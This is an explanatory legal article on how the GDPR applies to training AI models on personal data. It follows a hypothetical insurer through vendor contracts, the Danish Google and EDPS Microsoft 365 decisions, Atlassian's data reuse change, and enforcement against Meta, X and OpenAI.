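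Under the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Commission presented this as a way to write case law, especially *EDPS v SRB*, into the GDPR.

In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They argue that it contradicts the judgment it is supposed to codify, because the Court held that data can also become personal for the sender when a recipient can identify the person. If the insurer gives coded claims to an analytics firm that cannot identify anyone, and the firm passes them to a model vendor that can, the proposal would let the firm treat the claims as non-personal, but the case law would not. The two authorities also fear that companies would split up their operations artificially to escape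 the GDPR.

EU regulators see no need for the article on AI training, because Opinion 28/2024 already allows companies to rely on legitimate interests. If lawmakers keep it, the regulators want it to mention the three-step test, define "operation", strengthen the right to object and require more transparency, according to Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws*.

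The EDPB and EDPS accept that developers cannot always keep all sensitive data out of a training set. But they want the exception to cover only incidental and residual data, and they want that limit written into the law's articles. Kaufmann (2026) explains in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus* that the exception would not extend to sensitive data at the core of an AI system. It would therefore not cover a model trained to assess medical certificates.

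The member states want to keep the existing definition, but they support the change on AI in the position they agreed in the Council in October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), their version would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many vendors already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

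Privacy campaigners object to the proposed changes. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the activist Max Schrems warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. In *AI*, his organisation, noyb, criticises "massive loopholes for AI" in the Council's text. Rudl (2026) likewise argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council is making data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection.

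These warnings go somewhat further than the wording Cornelißen describes. That wording refers to Article 6(1)(f), so companies would still have to show necessity and balance their interests against those of the people concerned. The danger is that companies and courts will treat the new article as a sign that the balance normally favours training. A rule on the legal basis also would not by itself make training compatible with the purpose of handling a claim, so our insurer probably still could not share its files to train a vendor's general model.

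None of these changes is law yet. The Omnibus's separate amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but the Council and the European Parliament must still agree on the changes to the GDPR. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any part of the text may change in the negotiations that follow.

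## May a processor train on its customers' data?

A vendor can train a model for one customer, on that customer's instructions, and remain a processor. If it trains a model that it offers to all its customers, it pursues its own purpose and is a controller for the training. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train such models on business data unless the customer allows it. But an agent also sends data to the companies that provide its tools, and their contracts may let them use the data to "improve the service".

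### What each company must do before training starts

Suppose the insurer's model vendor wants to train its next general model on last year's claim files. The insurer has instructed the vendor only to read the files and draft decisions. Training would exceed those instructions, and under Article 28(10) the vendor would become a controller for the training while remaining a processor for the drafting. The EDPB (2022) notes in the French version of its guidelines on controllers and processors that the vendor could also face sanctions for exceeding its instructions.

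The vendor can avoid this breach by asking first, and the AEPD accepts that reuse of this kind may be lawful. But permission does not turn the training into work for the insurer. The insurer would be disclosing claim files to another controller, and both companies would have duties:

- The insurer must establish that training is compatible with handling claims, or obtain consent from the people concerned.
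- The insurer needs a legal basis for the disclosure, and an Article 9 exception if the files include health data.
- The vendor needs its own legal basis for the training, and its own Article 9 exception.
- Under Article 13(3), the insurer must tell the claimant about the new purpose before it discloses her data. Under Article 14, the vendor must inform her too, unless she already has the information.

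An administrator at the insurer who ticks a box allowing training gives the insurer's permission, not the claimant's consent. The vendor therefore cannot use that tick as its legal basis, and would normally have to rely on legitimate interests.

Some contracts might try to avoid this by wording the permission as an instruction, for example "Customer instructs Vendor to use Customer Data to improve its models". Under the functional test, the wording matters less than who decided on the training and why. If the vendor chooses the data and the model, sells the result to everyone and would do the same without this customer, the decision is the vendor's. The fact that the customer also gets a better service cannot alone make the vendor a processor, because customers benefit from almost all product development.

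### The French regulator's conditions for reuse

France's regulator, the CNIL, published a note on this problem on 12 January 2022. According to Cooley's *France issues processor guidelines on reusing personal data*, the note covers processors that want to improve their products or develop new ones. It predates ChatGPT, but datenrecht.ch's *CNIL* mentions machine learning services as a typical case. Like the EDPB, the CNIL regards a processor that reuses data for its own purposes as a controller that may face sanctions, according to Hunton's *CNIL published guidelines on re-use of personal data by data processors*.

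The customer can permit the reuse under these conditions, which datenrecht.ch summarises:

- **Compatibility.** The customer checks whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the data subject has consented to it or the law requires it.
- **A specific use.** The customer carries out this check for a particular processing operation. It cannot authorise reuse in general and in advance.
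- **Writing.** The authorisation must be in writing, which can be electronic.
- **Information.** The customer informs the data subjects, including about any right to object. It can agree that the vendor will do this instead.
- **The vendor's own compliance.** As the new controller, the vendor must make sure its processing complies with the GDPR.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the customer can refuse the reuse even if it passes the compatibility test. Cooley adds that the test is for data the customer originally collected on a legal basis other than consent. An insurer that obtained explicit consent to read a medical certificate would therefore have to ask the claimant again before sharing it for training.

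The CNIL gives the example of a processor using the data to improve its cloud computing services, which could be compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards such as anonymising the data if the processor does not need to identify anyone. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that using the data to look for new customers would most likely fail the compatibility test.

The ban on general authorisations affects ordinary contracts most. According to Baker McKenzie's *French data protection authority issues guidance on the reuse of personal data*, the authorisation can be part of the service contract, as long as it covers a specific use. If the contract says only "Vendor may use Customer Data to improve its services", the insurer has no specific use to assess. The insurer could assess a request to use 4,000 luggage claims from 2025, without names, to train the component that reads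 receipts.

The note leaves the harder judgment to the customer, which may know little about the vendor's training methods. It also does not bind courts or regulators in other countries. Still, its conditions follow closely from the GDPR's text, and in two later decisions, regulators applied similar reasoning to standard software.

### Google's software in Danish schools

Many Danish schools use Chromebooks, which run Google's ChromeOS, and the office software Google Workspace for Education. In July 2022 Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, banned the municipality of Helsingør from processing personal data with these products. It suspended the ban in September. By late October it had ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to document their data flows and correct their contracts. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, then worked out with Google which company was responsible for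 what.

Datatilsynet's decision *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (30 January 2024) describes Google as a processor for the content of pupils' documents in Workspace. Google had agreed not to use this content to improve its products. It was a controller for data about how pupils used Workspace, and for all personal data in ChromeOS and the Chrome browser. Google concluded the ChromeOS terms with the pupils and their parents, not with the municipalities.

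Google divided its own uses of the data into two groups. The "original purposes" included delivering the services, making them more secure and reliable, and complying with the law. The "derived purposes" were maintaining and improving the products, measuring their performance, and developing new features and services. Google said its engineers studied large pseudonymised datasets, for example to see how often a feature failed, and had no interest in individual pupils.

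KL wanted to assess the disclosure in two stages. The municipalities would first need a legal basis for giving Google the data to deliver the service. Google's later use of the data for product development would count as Google's own further processing. Datatilsynet rejected this approach because the contract already provided for the derived purposes. The municipalities knew about those purposes when they disclosed the data, so they had to justify all the purposes together. The regulator distinguished this from a case where the recipient thinks of a new use after receiving the data.

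KL also argued that schools could not prepare pupils for the future with outdated tools. Datatilsynet agreed that teaching software has to develop, but accepted only the original purposes, not the derived ones. The derived purposes included the general development of products that Google offers on the open market, which strengthens Google's market position. The data also came from children who had no choice about using the software. The municipalities relied on Article 6(1)(e), which covers public tasks, but Datatilsynet found nothing in the law on schools to suggest that parliament had intended this use of pupils' data. Pseudonymising and aggregating the data made the processing less intrusive, but did not provide a legal basis for it.

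The regulator gave the municipalities until 1 August 2024 to comply and suggested three ways to do so. The municipalities could stop sending the data, Google could stop using it for the derived purposes, or parliament could pass a sufficiently clear law.

Google agreed to stop processing the data for its own derived purposes, according to *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (Hummelgaard and Mogensen, 2024), an answer from Denmark's justice ministry to parliament. On 10 July 2024 Datatilsynet found that this satisfied the order. It warned that vague, unclear or secret terms must not prevent a controller from assessing its processor. A controller must also be able to suspend the processing if the supplier changes the service in a way that breaks the law.

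In January 2026 Datatilsynet expressed serious criticism of 51 municipalities, this time mainly over Google's sub-processors outside the EU. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports that Datatilsynet also warned them that they would probably break the law if they ignored KL's instructions for configuring the software to exclude processing that lacked a legal basis. The municipalities therefore still had to configure the software correctly after Google's concession. According to Datatilsynet, they could have avoided the whole case by assessing the products before buying them.

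EDPB's *Icelandic SA* reports that Iceland's regulator reached a similar result and fined the municipality of Kópavogur €19,907. The municipality could not show how Google's use of pupils' data for its own purposes was compatible with providing compulsory education.

### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

Switching suppliers might not have solved the problem. IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024) reports that Datatilsynet saw a "corresponding issue" for schools planning to move to Microsoft 365. Two weeks later, the EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions, published findings on the European Commission, one of Microsoft's largest public customers.

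The EDPS opened its investigation in May 2021 under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions. An earlier investigation had found problems with the institutions' Microsoft contract, and the EDPS had indications that several remained in the new contract, signed that month. In its full decision of 8 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) welcomed some improvements, such as clearer processor obligations for Microsoft and detailed audit rights. It analysed processing for "business operations" separately from processing to provide the service.

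EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) lists the infringements. On purpose limitation, the Commission had failed to:

- specify which types of data Microsoft could collect for which purposes
- make sure that those purposes were specified and explicit
- give sufficiently clear instructions and ensure that Microsoft processed data to provide its services only on those instructions
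- assess whether any further processing was compatible with the original purposes
- assess whether it was necessary and proportionate to send the data to Microsoft's Irish company and its sub-processors in Europe

The fourth finding is the most useful here. The Commission broke the law by not carrying out the compatibility assessment, so the EDPS did not have to prove that Microsoft's uses were incompatible. The EDPS also found infringements concerning transfers abroad and disclosures to authorities.

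Microsoft objected that the EDPS was judging the contract as it stood on an "arbitrarily selected" date in 2021, which would "needlessly harm" Microsoft's reputation. The EDPS replied that it may issue a reprimand even for an infringement that has ended. It reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to bring the processing into compliance by 9 December 2024. From that date, the Commission also had to suspend data flows to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries without an adequacy decision.

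The EDPS closed the case on 11 July 2025. In the letter *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, EDPS head Wiewiórowski (2025) states that the Commission was now in control of its use of the software. It had specified the data and purposes, issued binding instructions, and taken measures to keep these limits in place if Microsoft changed how the services work. Microsoft would process the data only to provide its services to the Commission. The letter allows further processing only for compatible purposes in the public interest and where the law requires it, which leaves Microsoft little room to use the data for its own product development.

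EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) says that the closure does not confirm compliance with rules the investigation did not examine. The Commission had far more bargaining power than most customers, yet it still needed 16 months after the decision to comply. It has made the improved terms available to other EU institutions, but our insurer cannot use them.

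### What can a clause on improving the service allow?

Both decisions concern public bodies, and neither involves training a language model. The Danish reasoning on the legal basis does not apply directly to the insurer, because a private company can rely on legitimate interests. But the requirements on purposes and instructions are much the same for public bodies and private companies. Mason Hayes & Curran's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 breached data protection law* notes that the GDPR imposes equivalent requirements on private companies and advises them to check that their data processing agreements are detailed enough.

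The CNIL and Datatilsynet may seem to disagree, since the CNIL accepts that improving a cloud service can be a compatible purpose. However, the CNIL's example depends on safeguards such as anonymisation, whereas Google used pseudonymised data about children who could not refuse. The two positions suggest that the answer depends on what the vendor improves, with which data, and for whom:

| What the vendor wants to do | Likely position |
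|---|---|
| Fix a fault in the insurer's own agent | Part of the service; the vendor is a processor |
| Make the service more secure and reliable | Datatilsynet accepted this for schools; easiest to defend with technical data |
| Use statistics to improve a product for all customers | The vendor is a controller; possible after a compatibility test, especially with anonymous data |
| Develop new products | The same, but with a weaker link to the original purpose |
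| Train a shared model on customers' documents and messages | The vendor is a controller; hard to justify, and for health data it normally requires explicit consent |

A clause that allows a vendor to "improve the service" could cover all five rows, so the insurer should ask the vendor to name the data, the product and the purpose, and to exclude the content of claim files. If the vendor refuses to be specific, the insurer cannot carry out the compatibility test, and the EDPS treated the lack of such an assessment as an infringement in itself. The insurer also cannot argue that product development is the vendor's responsibility, because under the Danish decision a customer must take into account every purpose it knows about when it hands over the data.

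Many vendors limit such clauses to "de-identified" data. This helps only if nobody can reasonably identify the people afterwards. The vendor must also process the original personal data to de-identify it. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor classed anonymisation as further processing, which has to be compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility is usually easier to show for anonymisation than for training on the original files, but the customer still has to consider it.

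### Atlassian's plan to learn from its customers

Our insurer's agent might open a task for each claim in Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work, and look up the payment rules in Confluence, Atlassian's program for storing shared documents. Even if the model vendor never trains on the claim, the insurer has to know what Atlassian does with it.

Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* announced a change in how the company uses certain customer data. Until 17 August 2026, it used each customer's data only to improve the service for that customer, for example to show better search results. From that date, it would use the data to improve its products and AI features for all customers, and it could use what it learned from one product in another.

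Atlassian distinguishes two types of data. "In-app data" is the content that users create, such as the text of a Confluence page or the description and comments in a Jira task. "Metadata" includes numerical features, such as how complex a page is. It also includes phrases and topics common to many customers, taken from what people type in searches and in conversations with Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. Atlassian's example is "vacation policy". It leaves out rare phrases that might be unique to one customer.

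Secondary reports conflict on the default settings. The FAQs and Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* give the same ones:

| Highest active plan | Metadata | Can the customer refuse? | In-app data | Can the customer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes |

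The settings apply to a whole customer account. The most expensive active plan in the account determines the defaults, even if that plan is a trial. An insurer with several accounts has to check each one. Atlassian's AI features and the data use have separate settings, so switching off the features does not stop the data use. At first, the settings cover Jira, Confluence, Jira Service Management, shared features such as Rovo, and certain connectors to other software.

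Some customers are exempt, including government bodies, customers with HIPAA compliance and "certain" financial services companies. An insurer might belong to the last group, but it should check its settings to be sure. Schools are not exempt, even if the government runs them, which a Danish municipality would find hard to reconcile with the Google decision.

Atlassian says it removes direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, aggregates the data and applies controls against re-identification before using the data for all customers. If a customer opts out, Atlassian promises to remove its in-app data from the improvement datasets within 30 days and its metadata within 90 days. It also promises to retrain any models trained on that data. This is an unusually strong commitment, but the FAQs give no deadline for the retraining.

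Atlassian argues that more varied data will let it build better search and more useful agents for everyone. It gave customers 90 days to review the settings after making them available to all, and it lets every customer withhold content. It also promises not to sell the data. Its position on metadata is fairly close to the CNIL's example of improving a cloud service. Counting how many customers search for "vacation policy" does little harm if the result is truly anonymous.

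The objections are stronger for content. Free and Standard customers' content is used unless an administrator opts out, whereas the CNIL requires written authorisation for a specific use. If the administrator misses the notification, the content can be used without the customer having carried out a compatibility test. The purpose, improving "apps and experiences for all customers", is about as broad as the purposes Datatilsynet rejected.

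Removing names may not be enough either, because a Jira comment about dengue fever and a missed flight could still identify the claimant. Aggregation should reduce this risk, depending on how Atlassian does it. The claimant probably doesn't know her insurer uses Jira.

Metadata raise a different problem because only Enterprise customers can refuse to let them be reused. The CNIL expects the customer to decide whether to allow reuse, but a Standard customer can avoid it only by paying for a higher plan or leaving. The customer may have no lawful way to stay on the Standard plan unless the metadata are anonymous and it can justify the processing used to anonymize them.

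The FAQs state that the change does not affect how Atlassian supports customers' GDPR compliance, but this does not establish whether the customer may lawfully contribute personal data. The insurer should turn off in-app data in every account and keep diagnoses out of Jira, where a claim number is usually enough. It should also assess the metadata and record the result.

### Fine-tuning a model for one customer

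The position is different if the insurer hires the vendor to make a model for the insurer's own use. The insurer selects 5,000 luggage and delay claims, removes names and health details, and uploads them with the decisions its staff made. The vendor's software runs these examples through an existing model and adjusts the model's parameters until its answers resemble the staff's decisions. The software saves the result as a separate version, or as a small set of additional parameters that it loads only for the insurer's requests. The shared model stays as it was, so other customers' answers do not change.

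The vendor trains the model, but the insurer decides why to train it, which claims to use, who may use the model and when to delete it. These decisions set the purpose and the essential means, so the vendor remains a processor and needs no legal basis of its own.

If the vendor used the examples or the finished model for its own purposes, it would be a controller for that use, despite the fine-tuning contract. This would include adding the insurer's claims to its general training data, offering the tuned model to a competing insurer, or reading the insurer's examples to improve its fine-tuning product. Recording how long the training took and how much computing power it needed would not make the vendor a controller, as long as those figures contain no personal data.

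A vendor that trains one model for several customers can still be a processor if it does not use their data or the model for its own purposes. If five insurers pooled their luggage claims and hired a vendor to train a shared model, the insurers would probably be joint controllers, and each would have to justify using its customers' data for the benefit of its competitors.

The data processing agreement should therefore name fine-tuning as a separate service and state that only the insurer may use the resulting model. It should also set a deletion date for the uploaded examples, because the vendor no longer needs them once the insurer has accepted the model. The duty to delete or return data at the end of the contract covers the tuned parameters as well as the files, unless the insurer can show that the model is anonymous.

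## What have European regulators and courts done about training on personal data?

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages. The companies had intended to collect the messages from users who connect an AI agent, or a similar personalised tool, to their email or messaging accounts. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says it does not comply with the GDPR.

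The non-users are people who write to someone who uses an agent, probably without knowing it. When the claimant lets a consumer agent read her mailbox, for example, her friend is a non-user. The household exemption does not cover the vendor, and the claimant cannot consent on her friend's behalf to training.

### How far the commitments reach

The DPC says it will make sure the companies keep their commitments and will take further action if necessary. Other companies it supervises now also know how it interprets the law. But the DPC did not name the companies that made the commitments or publish the wording, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover attachments or the notes an agent writes about a message and keeps in its memory.

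The DPC has not published a formal decision either, and it does not say which article of the GDPR the training would have broken. Its reference to an intrusion suggests that it had the balancing test for legitimate interests in mind. A company would struggle to pass that test if it trained on messages from people who had never dealt with the company. This argument seems sound, but no court has yet examined it in a case about private messages.

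The position on health data is less firm. The DPC told the companies not to train on special category data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which only restates the law. Several companies have promised not to use such data, and talks with the industry continue. If the claimant's agent opens the medical certificate in her mailbox, the commitment on private messages should protect it, if that commitment covers attachments. If the agent reads the same diagnosis in a health app, only the commitment on special category data would protect it, and some companies may not have made one.

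The DPC also does not address business use. The concern about third parties applies to our insurer too, because its claims mailbox contains emails from people who do not know that an agent reads them. However, the insurer's vendor is normally a processor that has promised not to train without permission, and the DPC does not discuss what happens when a business customer gives that permission.

The DPC also reminds people that they can opt out of training and encourages them to read the companies' policies. This advice is useful to the claimant, but her friend has never heard of the service and so can hardly opt out.

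### Supervision before launch

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually deals with new AI products through what it calls supervision. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which the DPC published in September 2026, describes this as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets it influence a product's design before any processing starts. Companies submit briefings and risk assessments, and DPC staff look for serious risks and make recommendations.

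Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way. The Data Protection Commission's (2026) summary of the report lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among the companies. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for 25% of the regulator's contact with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share, or about a fifth of all contact.

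Transparency is the most prominent problem. It came up in 72% of supervisory decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had a reason for saying little, for example that criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC replied that a company must inform people before it processes their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or attached to features people don't use.

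The other main concern was how companies rely on legitimate interests for training. The DPC also reports improvements in data minimisation and the protection of children.

Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. Dale Sunderland of the DPC told a conference in May 2026 that companies had mostly accepted them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). This is the regulator's own assessment, and a high acceptance rate could mean either that the DPC is persuasive or that it tends to ask for changes companies can easily make.

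### Public posts on Facebook and Instagram

Regulatory supervision led Meta to change its plan to train language models on public posts by adult users. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause the plan in the EU. The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common position, which led to Opinion 28/2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that by the time Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection process and added measures to de-identify the data and filter the model's output.

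Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the German consumer association that had brought the *Fashion ID* case, still considered the training unlawful and asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start (15 UKl 2/25).

The court held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and it saw no less intrusive method that would work as well. In the balancing test, it considered that Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find. Meta had also promised to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could object, or make their posts private, before the training began.

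Special category data were harder to deal with because people often mention illness, religion and politics in public posts. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public covers a user's post about her own diagnosis, but not what she writes about someone else. For posts about other people, the court relied on *GC and Others*, a judgment on search engines, to conclude that the ban on processing such data would apply to Meta only once the person concerned asked for the data to be removed.

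This is generous to Meta. Suppose the claimant's friend had written in a public post that the claimant had dengue fever. The claimant could ask for its removal only if she found the post and suspected that Meta was training on it. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping use the same judgment more cautiously.

The Cologne ruling led Hamburg's regulator to drop its own plans for urgent measures against Meta a few days later. But because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a summary assessment, and a full trial could end differently. The ruling also offers little help to a company that wants to train on private messages or insurance claims, because much of the reasoning depends on the posts being public.

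### The Irish case against X

X had already started using European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead regulator had used such powers against an AI developer before.

Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It made that undertaking permanent in September, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

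The undertaking applied only to those three months of posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok. The inquiry can lead to a fine or an order to change the processing. The DPC had already opened an inquiry into Google in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the regulator wanted to know whether Google had carried out a data protection impact assessment for PaLM 2, the predecessor of its Gemini models.

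### Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, went further than its Irish counterpart and fined a developer over training. The case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and age checks for users.

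The Garante kept investigating, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had:

- trained ChatGPT on personal data without identifying an adequate legal basis
- failed to inform people properly about the processing
- failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages
- failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

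OpenAI also had to pay for a six-month public awareness campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome accepted the first, that the Garante had no power to issue the decision, and annulled the fine and the campaign requirement without examining the other nine.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represented OpenAI, calls the case a landmark. OpenAI won completely, but the court did not say that the training was lawful. PPC Land (2026), which sets out the reasoning the court published in May, notes that the Garante's findings on legal basis, transparency and age checks remain untested.

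### The lead-authority rule

The Garante lost because of a rule about which regulator may act. When a company processes the data of people in several EU countries, Article 56 of the GDPR puts one lead authority in charge, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This is often the DPC, because many large US technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

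The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. In the 2021 WhatsApp case, for example, the EDPB required a higher fine than the DPC had proposed, and the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each regulator can act in its own country. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault, and the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's main EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had formally opened enforcement proceedings, but it did not issue its final decision for almost nine more months.

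The Court of Rome followed a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that move or create their main establishment during an investigation. It held that the case passes to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already adopted its final decision. The Garante argued that this rule applied only to ongoing infringements, and that OpenAI's early breaches had ended. The court disagreed, because it would then have to examine the infringements before deciding which authority could investigate them.

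The court's rule is easy to apply, and other regulators investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Dublin. But the Garante's position had some basis. In a May 2024 report, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce mentioned the transfer of cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The court's reading also lets a company take a case away from a regulator by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere before the regulator finishes. The court made no finding on whether OpenAI had intended this.

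Under Italian procedure, the Garante can challenge the judgment only before the Court of Cassation, on points of law. When the judgment came out in March, the Garante said it needed to see the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. No appeal had been reported by early December 2026, although this does not rule one out. Unless the judgment is overturned, the DPC will decide whether to pursue the matter.

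Our insurer could face two regulators under this rule if it is based in Madrid and buys model calls from a vendor's Irish subsidiary. Under Recital 36 of the GDPR, the controller's lead authority takes charge of cases that involve both the controller and its processor, so Spain's AEPD would lead an investigation into how the insurer handles claims. If the vendor trained on those claims for its own purposes, Ireland's DPC would lead the investigation into that training.

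### Has any fine for generative AI survived?

In April 2025 Italy's Garante fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary on the Rome judgment, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", seems to leave out this fine.

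The text of the commentary describes the fine on OpenAI as the only final decision on breaches linked to ChatGPT's launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023, which is a narrower claim than the subtitle makes. It also describes the fine as the only final decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. This broader claim is harder to defend, because the Garante's findings against Replika concern the state of the service in early February 2023.

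In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on another developer, the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters. The Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the fine was for gaps in the privacy information, a late impact assessment, the late appointment of an EU representative, and weak protection of minors.

The argument that succeeded against the Garante in Rome would probably not help either company. Luka had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority. The same seems to be true of Character.AI's owner, because only companies without an EU establishment need a representative there.

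Even if both fines stand, they have little bearing on training. According to Radiocor, the Character.AI decision concerns how the company ran its service. In the Replika case, the Garante dealt with the service first and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. The fine on OpenAI, though no longer in force, therefore remains the main attempt to punish a developer for training a general model without a legal basis.

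### Do negotiated commitments work better than fines?

Negotiations have produced results much faster than formal decisions have:

| Measure | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irish talks about private messages (2026) | Weeks | Unpublished commitments |
| Irish court action against X (2024) | Days to a suspension, about a month in all | Permanent undertaking, no ruling |
| Italian ban on ChatGPT (2023) | Weeks | Notice, opt-out and age checks |
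| Italian fine on OpenAI (2024) | 19 months after the ban | Annulled 16 months later |
| Irish inquiry into Google's use of location data (2020–2026) | About six years | €403 million fine |

The Google inquiry shows how slow the formal process can be, although it did not concern training. It began in 2020, according to the Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). Rudl (2026) argues in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* that the delay is further proof that Ireland has an enforcement problem.

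Google may not pay its fine for years. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), companies don't owe the DPC's fines until a court confirms them, and they have paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion, or less than 0.5%.

Quick action matters more for training than for most other uses of data because training is hard to undo, whereas a company can stop showing an unlawful advertisement the next day. A promise the company makes before training starts can therefore protect people better than a large fine six years later.

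But other companies learn little about the law from a negotiated commitment, especially if the regulator does not publish its reasons. Regulators also need clearer law. A March 2026 comparison of 19 guidelines and regulatory actions, cited by PPC Land, found deep disagreement about the legal basis for training despite an apparent consensus.

Informal commitments also avoid the procedure that gives other regulators a right to object. If the DPC had prepared a draft decision on private messages, the regulators in Spain or Germany could have asked for stricter terms and taken a dispute to the EDPB. They may still be involved, since the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes close cooperation with other European regulators on AI training, but the public can't see what they asked for.

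If X broke its undertaking, it could face consequences in court, because it gave the undertaking in court proceedings. A company that broke a commitment made only to the DPC would face no penalty for the breach itself. The DPC would have to open an inquiry into the training, which could take years.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary credits regulators with real changes at Meta, X and OpenAI, but distinguishes those changes from formal enforcement that sets precedent and shows the rest of the market what the rules are.

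So far, fines have not supplied that precedent either. The Italian decision was overturned on a question of competence. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely upheld the findings against Amazon, so a case can clarify the law even when the fine is annulled. Among these cases, the fullest judicial reasoning on AI training came from a court in Cologne, where a consumer association brought the case and no regulator had imposed a fine.

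Commitments are therefore the better way to stop a harmful plan before it starts, provided that the regulator is willing to go to court when a company refuses. That willingness probably also makes other companies more cooperative. But commitments cannot replace a decision that other companies, and the people whose data is involved, can read and rely on. The DPC could partly make up for this without a long inquiry by naming the companies and publishing their commitments in full, along with its legal reasons.

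Until it does, the insurer should not assume that its vendor gave a commitment, or that any commitment covers business accounts. It can ask the vendor to confirm both in writing and to agree to a contractual ban on training, which the insurer could enforce itself.

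## Who answers for errors, breaches and deletion requests?

Fines go to the state, and the commitments that regulators negotiate with companies do not compensate anyone. A person harmed has to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles her to compensation from the controller or processor responsible. She can sue where the company has an establishment or where she lives, so she does not have to go to Dublin to sue a vendor's Irish subsidiary.

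### How Article 82 divides liability

A controller is liable for damage if the processing it is involved in infringes the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it failed to meet a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as keeping data secure, or if it acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it is not "in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

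Suppose the model vendor leaves a database unprotected and attackers copy the medical certificate from it. The insurer had also kept the certificate there for months without needing to. Both companies are responsible, so Article 82(4) makes each liable for the entire damage to ensure that the victim receives compensation. If a court sets the damage at €2,000, the claimant can collect all of it from the insurer without having to work out which company made which mistake.

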